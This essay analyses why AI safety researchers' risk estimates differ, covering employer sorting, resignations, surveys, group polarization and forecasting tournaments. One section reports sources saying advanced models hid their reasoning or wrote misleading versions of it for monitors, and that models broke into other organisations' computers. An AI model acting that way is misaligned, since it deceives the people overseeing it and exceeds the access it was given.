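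Soares considered the statement too soft. It opened by saying that AI's benefits are not guaranteed, which he found a strange way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Kokotajlo, by contrast, revised his published forecasts to be substantially more optimistic that the world would choose a careful path. Speaking out collectively can therefore lower some people's risk estimates, since a danger looks more manageable when the people creating it say they want help.

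The letter's effect on the companies is harder to find. A month after its chief scientist signed, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. This didn't contradict the letter, which had asked only for preparations.

### Anonymous warnings

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared executives would put profits first.

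Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 16,000 people between them on LinkedIn, so even if all the sources had been employees, they would have been about 0.2% of the staff. They also knew about the debates and were willing to talk to a reporter. Their accounts are enough to establish that a serious disagreement exists, but not what share of employees is on each side.

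Both companies told Mills that they were responding. OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Pressure from employees may have contributed, but over the summer both companies also had to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which would have been enough reason to make these changes.

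Some people now want AI companies to keep their strongest models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping the models internal would also make it more important for employees to speak up, because hardly anyone else could report what the models do.

### The price of leaving

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's own, only after a set time at the company. At Anthropic, no shares vest in the first six months, so Coxon gave up all of his when he resigned after four months. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Axios assumes that when researchers resigned from other companies over safety after years of work, their shares had already vested.

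Leaving could also put vested shares at risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company's exit papers included a promise not to criticise it. He refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him vested shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take back vested shares and released former employees from most of these promises. How the financial cost of leaving affects who stays is a separate question from what such sacrifices show about a person's motives.

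Suppose an AI company has 100 safety researchers. Forty put the risk from AI at 5%, another 40 at 20%, and 20 at 60%, for a mean of 22%. Suppose also that working there bothers them as much as losing $100,000 for each percentage point of risk they estimate. A researcher at 60% would then give up as much as $6 million to leave.

| Cost of leaving | Who leaves | People remaining | Mean p(doom) of those remaining |
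|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Nobody | 100 | 22% |
| $3 million | Those at 60% | 80 | 12.5% |
| $1 million | Those at 20% and 60% | 40 | 5% |

When leaving is expensive, more of the worried employees stay, which keeps the company's average level of worry high. If the cost of leaving drops from $10 million to $3 million because shares have vested, the average falls by almost ten points without anyone becoming less worried. Anthropic's stock-market listing in autumn 2026 could have a similar effect, since employees who can sell their vested shares can more easily live without a salary. A wave of resignations over the following year would then be weak evidence that the staff had become more alarmed.

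In the model, worry makes people want to leave, but this isn't true of everyone. Someone who believes they can reduce the risk from inside has more reason to stay if they think the risk is higher, and this seems to describe Christiano. If most safety researchers think this way, making it easier to leave would mainly lead the less worried ones to go, and the average risk estimate within the company would rise. Whether most do probably depends on how much the company listens to them.

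Promises not to criticise a former employer change what outsiders can see, but not the average belief about risk. People who make them can leave but can't publicly voice their concerns, so an alarmed resignation looks like any other change of job. The known cases therefore over-represent people who refused to sign, never had to sign, or could bear the consequences.

### Whether advocates still count

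How these departures affect the field's average risk estimate depends on whom a survey includes. Researchers who turned to campaigning would be missing from a survey of technical researchers, but not from one that also includes advocates.

| Person | Change | Among technical safety researchers | With advocates included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | From research to public advocacy | Leave | Stay |
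| Kokotajlo | From governance work at OpenAI to forecasting and advocacy | Not members | Stays |
| Sharma | From safety research to poetry | Leaves | Leaves |
| Coxon | From training AI models to leaving the industry | Not a member | Joins if he makes campaigning his main work |
| Hubinger | None | Stays | Stays |

Coxon's resignation was the most famous exit of 2026, but it did not shrink the AI safety field. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not mainly on reducing catastrophic risk. If he becomes a full-time campaigner, he will join the field.

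Suppose 1,000 technical researchers include 40 whose mean p(doom) is 70%, while the other 960 have a mean of 20%. The overall mean is 22%. If all 40 become advocates, a survey of technical researchers will show a fall to 20%, while a survey of the whole field, including advocates, will still show 22%. If only half become advocates and the rest leave for unrelated work, the whole field's mean will be 21%.

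Surveys that recruit through conference papers, as Field's and Grace and colleagues' did, are likely to miss people who have left research to campaign. A guest list like the Summit's is more likely to include them. Worried people moving from the first kind of sample to the second could therefore explain part of the gap between the two kinds of survey, though probably too few have moved to explain much of it.

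## How optimists and pessimists sort across organisations

When someone moves from one AI safety employer to another, the field's average level of concern about AI risk stays the same, but the averages at both workplaces can change. If worried people tend to join worried colleagues and optimists tend to join optimists, each organisation can end up with a narrow range of views even when the range across the field is wide.

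### Nine people, three organisations

Nine people have p(doom)s between 5% and 70%, with a mean of 30%. The table divides them among three organisations in two ways.

| Organisation | Sorted | Mean | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 10%, 15% | 10% | 5%, 15%, 70% | 30% |
| B | 15%, 20%, 25% | 20% | 10%, 20%, 60% | 30% |
| C | 50%, 60%, 70% | 60% | 15%, 25%, 50% | 30% |

A survey that didn't ask about employers would get identical results in both cases. The difference lies in the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If organisation k has a share wₖ of the people, a mean of mₖ and an internal variance of vₖ, and M is the mean of the whole field, then

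total variance = Σ wₖ(mₖ − M)² + Σ wₖvₖ.

The first sum is the variance between organisations and the second is the variance within them. The total is 500 squared percentage points in both arrangements, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 points, close to the 24 points among respondents at the 2026 Summit. The variance between organisations is (20² + 10² + 30²)/3, or 467, in the sorted arrangement, which is 93% of the total, and zero in the mixed arrangement.

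If five people changed jobs, the mixed arrangement would become the sorted one. Organisation C's mean would rise from 30% to 60%, even though nobody had changed their mind, joined the field or left it. Staff at A would then have no colleagues above 15% and staff at C none below 50%, so both groups might misjudge what the rest of the field thinks.

### The 2021 survey

The best figures by employer come from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, from May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to roughly 117 people who worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, now closed), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, about 38%.

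For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger later broke down the answers to the second question by employer.

| Employer | People | Mean | Median |
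|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other named employer | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None named | 17 | 45% | 35% |

OpenAI's respondents, who are included in the middle row, had a mean of 21%. At least five people from FHI answered about 10% to both questions, except that one of them answered 15% to the second. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

Only five MIRI respondents named their employer, but their answers were close together. If their mean was exactly 80%, then with a median of 70% none of them could have answered below 60%. The gap between MIRI and everyone else contributes about 410 squared points of variance among the 27 people who named an employer, equivalent to a standard deviation of 20 points. Twelve of the 17 MIRI staff who received the survey either didn't reply or didn't name their employer, so views across MIRI as a whole may have varied more.

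The wording of the questions probably widened the spread of answers. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. If colleagues tend to interpret such wording alike, some of the apparent disagreement between organisations about the risk may be disagreement about what counts as a drastic loss.

Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would answer above 10% to something close to the first question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five, 11 (58%) answered above 10%. Bensinger thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, when he made the prediction with a researcher from outside MIRI. Sorting may also have contributed to the shortfall, since MIRI's staff were a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

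### Disagreement beyond the number

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. It reports more opposition to the field's standard views than its author expected, and concludes that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might think.

| View | Held it | Rejected it |
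|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe by taking over | 7 | 2 |
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| The last stretch of progress to superintelligence will be very fast | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| AI development should slow down | 3 | 1 |

The other interviewees didn't discuss the point or took no clear side. People with different fears also wanted different remedies. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at around 5%, so she favoured releasing models openly to spread the benefits. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open models as the main existential threat.

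The author chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the split. But they all took the risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, though many interviewees criticised it. If MIRI was still as pessimistic as in 2021, including its staff would have widened the range of views. The interviews don't compare employers, so the disagreements could be between organisations or within them.

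### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

Nobody appears to have published staff's risk estimates by employer in 2025 or 2026. The Summit's organisers didn't break down their results this way. In Field's 2025 survey, most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so the gap it found between them and other experts could partly reflect that programme.

The closest substitute for p(doom) data by company is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which staff at Anthropic signed at about five times the rate of staff at Google. Yet differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for only about 2% of the variance in who signed on the counts Zvi quotes, or about 8% with Fore's smaller headcount for Anthropic. These shares are small because most employees at all three companies didn't sign. A fivefold difference between companies therefore doesn't mean that colleagues agree with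 each other, although the same calculation for p(doom) could give a much higher share.

The list of signatories gives some idea of the other companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 62 people from Meta and 533 from Anthropic, using a copy of the list made on the first day. Zvi found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously missing.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he compared its staff with those of OpenAI, his previous employer. Nolan quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". This is one person's observation, and he spent much less time at Anthropic than at OpenAI. TechSpot dates his time at OpenAI from July 2023 to July 2026, which leaves about two months at Anthropic, although Axios reports four.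 He worked on pretraining at both companies, so he may have seen little of OpenAI's safety teams. He may also have been inclined to see a contrast because he had chosen to move.

Coxon's remark fits Anthropic's habit of asking candidates about its mission. It also fits the low OpenAI figure from 2021, but that figure came from people working on long-term risk, and Coxon was describing staff in general.

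### The Summit's guest list

Sorting makes a survey's result depend heavily on which organisations it reaches. The 2021 mean estimates were 80% for MIRI and 28% for other named employers. At those means, a sample with 2% of its respondents from MIRI would average 29%, and one with half from MIRI would average 54%.

In a second survey from 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 75 people, many of them at the same organisations, about existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean estimate was 23%, compared with 40% on Bensinger's second question. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer was from MIRI, compared with five of Bensinger's 27. But removing those five would lower Bensinger's mean only to 35%, so most of the gap must have other causes. The second survey's list of answers had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Some of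 Bensinger's respondents may also have raised their answers because they knew he worked at MIRI.

The Summit survey of February 2026 set off an argument about how its respondents were selected. A commenter named Jan wrote that the organisers had chosen guests largely for agreement with the circle around Constellation and Trajan House, shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford where many AI safety and effective altruism groups work. Jan guessed that this circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He objected to inviting people partly for their views, giving them memos by the circle's central figures, polling them and then presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders.

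One of the organisers accepted that the guest list leaned this way and thought that was fair for an event about existential risk. But the organiser thought the memos had less influence than Jan implied, because many guests had probably answered before reading them. The memos Jan had in mind were also about people using AI to seize power, so they were more likely to affect answers about where money should go than to affect estimates of total risk.

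A second commenter named five groups outside that circle: MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers who focus on society and on interactions among many AI systems. A guest thought about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. The second commenter proposed a stricter test: whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI. The commenter guessed that the Summit would get a middling score.

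More people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the average, and more academics would probably have lowered it. The mean of 34% could therefore be roughly right for a broader field while the spread is too narrow. Another commenter said that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect human-level AI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security, so even a broader guest list might miss them.

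Even a perfectly fair choice of organisations would leave a sorted field harder to measure. If a survey picks organisations at random and questions m people in each, its n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of variance between organisations. Sixty people from 12 organisations, with half the variance between organisations, are worth only 20 people picked separately, because each extra colleague partly repeats what the others have already said. To reduce the error, the organisers would do better to add organisations than to add guests from the same ones.

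### Whether beliefs choose employers or employers shape beliefs

Each company's average belief would look the same whether staff chose the company because of their beliefs or picked up those beliefs at work. There is better evidence from American politics, because researchers can link millions of careers to voter records. In *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, Chinoy and Koenen (2024) studied about 1.1 million people who changed jobs once between 2013 and 2021. They compared the 2016 party registration of people who made similar moves at different times, for example from workplace A to workplace B in 2015 and in 2017. The person who moved in 2017 had not yet arrived at B, so any resemblance to B's staff must come from selection. For the person who moved in 2015, the resemblance reflects selection plus any effect of working at B.

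They attribute about 80% of the link between workers' politics and the politics of their workplace to selection, and about 20% to the workplace's influence. That influence fell almost entirely on people who hadn't registered with either party at the start. For them, going from a workplace with no Republicans to one with only Republicans raised the chance of registering as a Republican by five percentage points.

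Mild preferences are enough to produce this sorting. In Chinoy and Koenen's experiments, the median Democrat or Republican would give up about 3% of their pay for a similar job that suited their politics, and a model based on these preferences produced about as much segregation as they observed. Employers also sort people. In Brazil, *Politics at Work* found that business owners employed workers from their own party about 50% more often than chance would predict.

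Some apparent sorting by employer reflects occupation or location. Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026) reports a study of over 45 million American workers. The average Democrat's co-workers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's, but only 2.9 points more after the researchers accounted for geography, industry and occupation. Similarly, part of the difference in risk beliefs between MIRI and OpenAI may come from the kinds of research they do, and would appear between any two groups whose research differed in the same way.

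People on the larger side of a field also meet less disagreement. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, reports that a typical Republican's workplace is about half Democrats, while a typical Democrat's is only about a third Republicans, partly because the workforce contains more Democrats. If pessimists outnumber optimists in AI safety, the typical pessimist will know fewer people who disagree with them than the typical optimist will.

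Chinoy and Koenen's method would work for p(doom) if someone surveyed staff before and after they changed employers. Suppose staff average 20% at one company and 40% at another. If people about to move from the first to the second already average 36%, and those who made the same move a year earlier average 40%, selection accounts for 16 of the 20 points and the new employer's influence for the other four.

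The split in AI could differ from the one in politics. Employers may influence p(doom) more than party registration, because people revise a probability more easily and because staff at an AI company may see evidence about unreleased models that outsiders can't. But if people with firm views are as hard to move on AI as on politics, employers would have the least influence at organisations that mostly hire people who are already worried, and more at large companies that recruit engineers who have thought little about the question.

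## Group polarization or selection

Chinoy and Koenen attributed about a fifth of the political link between workers and their workplaces to the workplace's influence. That share could be larger in AI safety because of group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean the same way to lean further after discussing a subject. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s. If group polarization explains the field's high estimates, people arrive with varied and often moderate p(doom)s, and conversations with worried colleagues then raise them.

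### The classic experiments

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published the best-known experiment in 1969. They asked French students how far they agreed with statements about Charles de Gaulle or about Americans, on a scale from −3 to +3. The students then discussed each statement in small groups until they agreed on one answer. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and the groups' answers were further from neutral on both. The shift persisted when students later answered individually.

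In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop put more prejudiced and less prejudiced people in separate groups to discuss race relations, without requiring them to reach agreement. *Group-Induced Extremization*, an early review of such studies by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages for both experiments.

| Groups and subject | Scale | Before | After | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
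| Students on de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Students on Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| More prejudiced people on race | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 11% |
| Less prejudiced people on race | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 3% |

Myers and Bishop's design is the closest to a field sorted by belief. They sorted people into groups by attitude, and discussion then widened the gap between the two kinds of group from 4.0 points to 6.4. Asking people the same questions twice without a discussion did not widen the gap.

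Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They grouped participants by city, either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, so each group heard mostly its own side. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

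One discussion moved the groups in the table by 3% to 11% of the scale. In Field's survey, safety researchers and other AI experts differed by about half the scale on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. Many conversations over several years could produce a gap that large, but each would probably add less than the one before, as people run out of new things to tell each other.

A group's average can also become more extreme when a dissenter moves towards the neutral point. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, whose average is 1.5. If the dissenter moves to 0, the average rises to 2, although nobody has become more extreme. Lamm and colleagues think that much of the effect in the early experiments came from minorities giving way like this, but not all of it, because groups can also shift when everyone starts on the same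 side.

The two versions of group polarization would look different inside a safety organisation. In the weaker version, minorities give way, so the few sceptics adopt the majority view while the most worried staff keep their estimates. In the stronger version, people who put the risk at 30% talk each other up to 50%. A survey that reported only the average couldn't distinguish the two, because the average would rise in both.

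Discussion can also push a group in one direction wherever it starts. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied over 500 mock juries and found that they awarded systematically more money than their median juror had wanted before discussion. The researchers suggest that arguments for a higher award have a built-in advantage. Something similar could apply to risk, since it is easier to argue for caution than to tell a colleague that a possible catastrophe needs less attention. If so, even a group that started with low estimates might drift upwards, but nobody has shown this for p(doom).

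### Arguments and comparison

Psychologists usually explain polarization in two ways. One is that discussion brings out arguments that some members hadn't heard, mostly on the side the group already favoured. Suppose four people know eight arguments between them, six for a high p(doom) and two for a low one, and each person starts with three of the six and one of the two. After they have shared everything, each knows all eight, and the margin in favour of a high p(doom) has doubled from two arguments to four.

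The other explanation is comparison with the rest of the group. People like to hold the view their group admires, and many think of themselves as a little ahead of the average. Someone who considers 20% a bold estimate, and then learns that their colleagues say 30%, may move to 35% to stay ahead. Comparison needs no arguments, so seeing a list of colleagues' numbers should be enough to cause this shift. AI safety researchers often see such lists, because people in the field publish their p(doom)s and quote each other's.

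An outsider learns nothing about AI when researchers change their estimates because of social comparison, but changing them because of new arguments may be what a careful person should do. Suppose five researchers start at 10%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Using only their own evidence, each should move to 18%. If they share their findings, the five pieces together favour catastrophe by 32 to 1, and all five researchers should move to 78%. Discussion would have made their estimates far more extreme, and the change would be justified.

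That result depends on the five pieces of evidence being separate. If all five researchers had read the same paper, they should have stayed at 18%. And if a community has searched harder for arguments on one side, as Sempere thinks has happened with AI risk, members who share their arguments all end up with the same one-sided set.

### Counting the same evidence several times

*A potential problem with group epistemics* describes how people can count the same evidence twice without noticing. In its example, Alice investigates whether AGI will arrive within 20 years and becomes more confident that it will. Bob reads mostly the same sources and reaches a similar view. He then treats Alice's agreement as further evidence and ends up more confident than she is, even though her opinion contains nothing he hadn't already read.

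The essay models this with people who form their beliefs one after another, each having one piece of evidence and knowing the beliefs of everyone before them. If the tenth person treats those beliefs as independent, the essay's formula counts the first person's evidence ten times. The real error could be much larger, because the people in between make the same mistake and pass it on. If everyone adds up the beliefs they hear, the weight of the first person's evidence doubles with each person after the second, and the tenth person counts it 256 times.

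For example, suppose five people all start with a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The first finds evidence that favours catastrophe by two to one, and each of the other four finds evidence that favours safety by two to one. The combined evidence favours safety by eight to one, so they should end at about 1.4%. But the second person hears the first, weighs that belief against their own evidence and stays at 10%. The third hears one worried person and one neutral person and also stays at 10%, as do the fourth and fifth. One early piece of evidence has cancelled four later ones, and the group appears to have found no evidence either way.

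An information cascade is a related problem that can arise even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose people decide in turn whether to join a field, and each has a private hunch about whether the risk is high or low, which is right two times in three. They can see what earlier people did but not why. If the first two join, the third should join too, even with a hunch that the risk is low, because two hunches outweigh one. The same reasoning applies to everyone after, so a thousand people may join because of two hunches. If the risk is low, there is a one in nine chance that the first two hunches are both wrong.

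Cascades depend on people seeing only each other's yes-or-no choices. Someone who joins the field and gives a risk estimate of 15% tells others more than someone who only joins, so the field's habit of exchanging numbers offers some protection. People can still count the same evidence twice, because they can't tell from an estimate which papers or colleagues it was based on.

Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. It becomes a problem when many people defer to the same few and an outsider counts each person's view as independent evidence. If 50 people put the risk at 30% and 40 of them took the figure from someone else in the group, there are at most ten independent estimates.

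### What each explanation predicts

Selection and polarization can produce the same average but predict different histories for the people in the group.

| Observation | If selection explains the agreement | If polarization does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates on arrival | Already close to the group's | Lower, and closer to outsiders' |
| The same person some years later | About the same | Higher |
| Similar applicants who narrowly missed a place | As worried as those who got in | Less worried, with a growing gap |
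| People who move to a less worried workplace | Keep their estimates | Drift back down |

Finding out whether people become more worried after joining the field requires following the same newcomers over time. Comparing new arrivals with long-serving staff on a single day can mislead. If less worried people tend to leave sooner, the veterans will look more worried than the newcomers even if none of them has changed their mind.

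Whether a case counts as polarization or selection depends partly on where the group begins. Someone who spent two years reading LessWrong before applying for a job may arrive with the same p(doom) as their new colleagues. For the employer this is selection, but the forum may have raised the person's estimate before they applied. Newcomers' estimates may also rise because AI has changed. If a new model alarms everybody, estimates should rise both inside and outside the field, and only the extra rise inside could come from colleagues.

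### Friends who would have agreed anyway

Researchers could also map who talks to whom and see whether people's p(doom)s follow those of their friends. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved that such data generally can't separate influence from homophily, the tendency to choose similar friends. In their opening example, Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Joey may have inspired Ian, the two may have become friends through a shared love of thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them.

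Their argument applies to p(doom). Joey's estimate last year gives a researcher some information about his temperament, such as how readily he trusts long abstract arguments. Because people with similar temperaments become friends, the estimate also gives some information about his friend Ian's temperament, which affects Ian's estimate this year. Joey's old estimate therefore predicts Ian's new one even if they have never discussed AI.

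Adding Ian's own estimate from last year to the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because one earlier answer doesn't reveal everything about his temperament. Adding a third friend or assuming that all the relationships are linear doesn't help either. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 recorded characteristics, and point out that an unrecorded one could still have shaped both their friendships and their behaviour.

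A more ingenious test uses one-sided friendships. In studying whether obesity spreads between friends, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. They assumed that shared temperament would show up equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people had no influence on each other. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and two people had a 50% chance of being potential friends if their traits were identical and about 5% if they were at opposite ends. The one-sided pattern still appeared, which can happen when people who are named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them. They probably do differ in AI safety, where many people follow a few prominent researchers.

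Social influence can also be mistaken for selection. Shalizi and Thomas show that if beliefs spread between friends, a trait can predict a belief without causing it. Suppose mathematicians mostly befriend mathematicians, and a few of them happen to become worried about AI. The worry spreads to their friends through conversation, and mathematicians then report high p(doom)s in a survey. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that mathematical people see the danger more clearly, or that the field selects for them.

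Researchers can solve this problem by measuring either all the traits that affect both friendship and belief, or enough traits to account for their link to either one. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), this is generally impossible unless researchers control the data collection and can afford very rich data. Shalizi and Thomas also mention a cheaper method, which compares the friend with someone just as similar who could not have had any influence. Chinoy and Koenen did much the same when they looked at people who had not yet arrived at a workplace.

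### The 2022 tournament

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the organisers decide who talks to whom. The largest experiment on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants answered dozens of forecasting questions about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, explained their reasoning and discussed it in teams. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast.

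*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The median AI expert still gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster still gave 2.13%.

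Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* offered explanations other than stubbornness for the continued disagreement. One said the debate's comment threads were so slow that they had forgotten their question by the time they got a reply. Another wanted video calls, and a third blamed strong team identities. Another commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The debate was therefore less thorough than its four-month length suggests, and the experts who finished it may not have been typical of those who started.

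Many of the experts also had ties to the community whose beliefs are in question. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who mostly talk to worried colleagues would make this mistake, but so would people who were worried before they had such colleagues, if they assumed that others think as they do.

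Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. This fits the fact that the most worried participants differed from the others on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts, who were the more worried group, were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Experts had given a probability of 21.4% to the score that AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and superforecasters 9.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts' smaller errors on test scores are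 only weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

### Eleven against eleven

One criticism of the tournament was that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

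Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds about 2100.

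The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
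| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Nearly all of the percentage-point narrowing came from the concerned side. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they hardly moved as a group.

Even this overstates the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public responded to GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also have mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted,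 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, though a reader noticed that the sceptics left out the opening point of the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people on more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks, and the concerned group gave 88%.

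The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about how quickly AI would change the world and about what counts as a good argument. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on. In Trammell's model, the people who stay to hear the later rounds are those willing to rely on such arguments, so an entry filter could produce this difference between the groups without any discussion inside the field. But people could also learn to trust long arguments by spending years in a community that enjoys them.

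Social influence did appear in the forecasts. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence than to simply conform. Both are possible, and if everyone waits for trusted peers to change their minds first, a group can hold its position long after individual members have begun to doubt it.

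### Drift among people who agree

The two projects show that informed people on opposite sides rarely change each other's minds in a few months, even when the organisers pay them to try. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and their estimates stayed near 0.1%, which counts against the idea that anybody who studies the case for AI risk will come to share the field's estimates. But the organisers had picked these sceptics because they had already considered the question and given low answers, so an undecided graduate student might react differently. At the Harvard event, newcomers' estimates rose after an hour, while those of self-described experts did not.

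Neither result rules out polarization, because the theory doesn't predict that opponents will persuade each other. Lamm and colleagues reviewed experiments in which groups shifted when most members leaned the same way, so that most of the arguments and social pressure favoured that side. They expected no such shift in an evenly split group, and the 2023 project had 11 people on each side, so there was always somebody ready to answer an argument for high risk. A lunch table at a safety organisation, where five people are worried and one is doubtful, is much more like the groups in Boulder.

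The project also started too late to detect drift. If the concerned participants had moved from 5% to 25% over years of conversation with colleagues, they would have finished drifting before it began, and their starting estimates would look the same as if they had always been worried. Eight weeks with sceptics didn't close the gap, but that could fit either history, because beliefs people pick up from friends can be as hard to shift as beliefs they bring with them.

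A direct test could follow the Colorado study more closely. A fellowship could randomly assign half of its new fellows to discuss p(doom) in small groups for an hour and the other half to read about it alone, collecting private estimates before and after. This would remove Shalizi and Thomas's problem because chance would decide who talks to whom. With 60 people in each half and a standard deviation of 10 points in individual changes, an extra rise of 5 points among those who talked would be almost three times its standard error. Precision would be somewhat lower in practice because people in the same discussion tend to move together.

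## How the field's estimates changed as it grew after 2022

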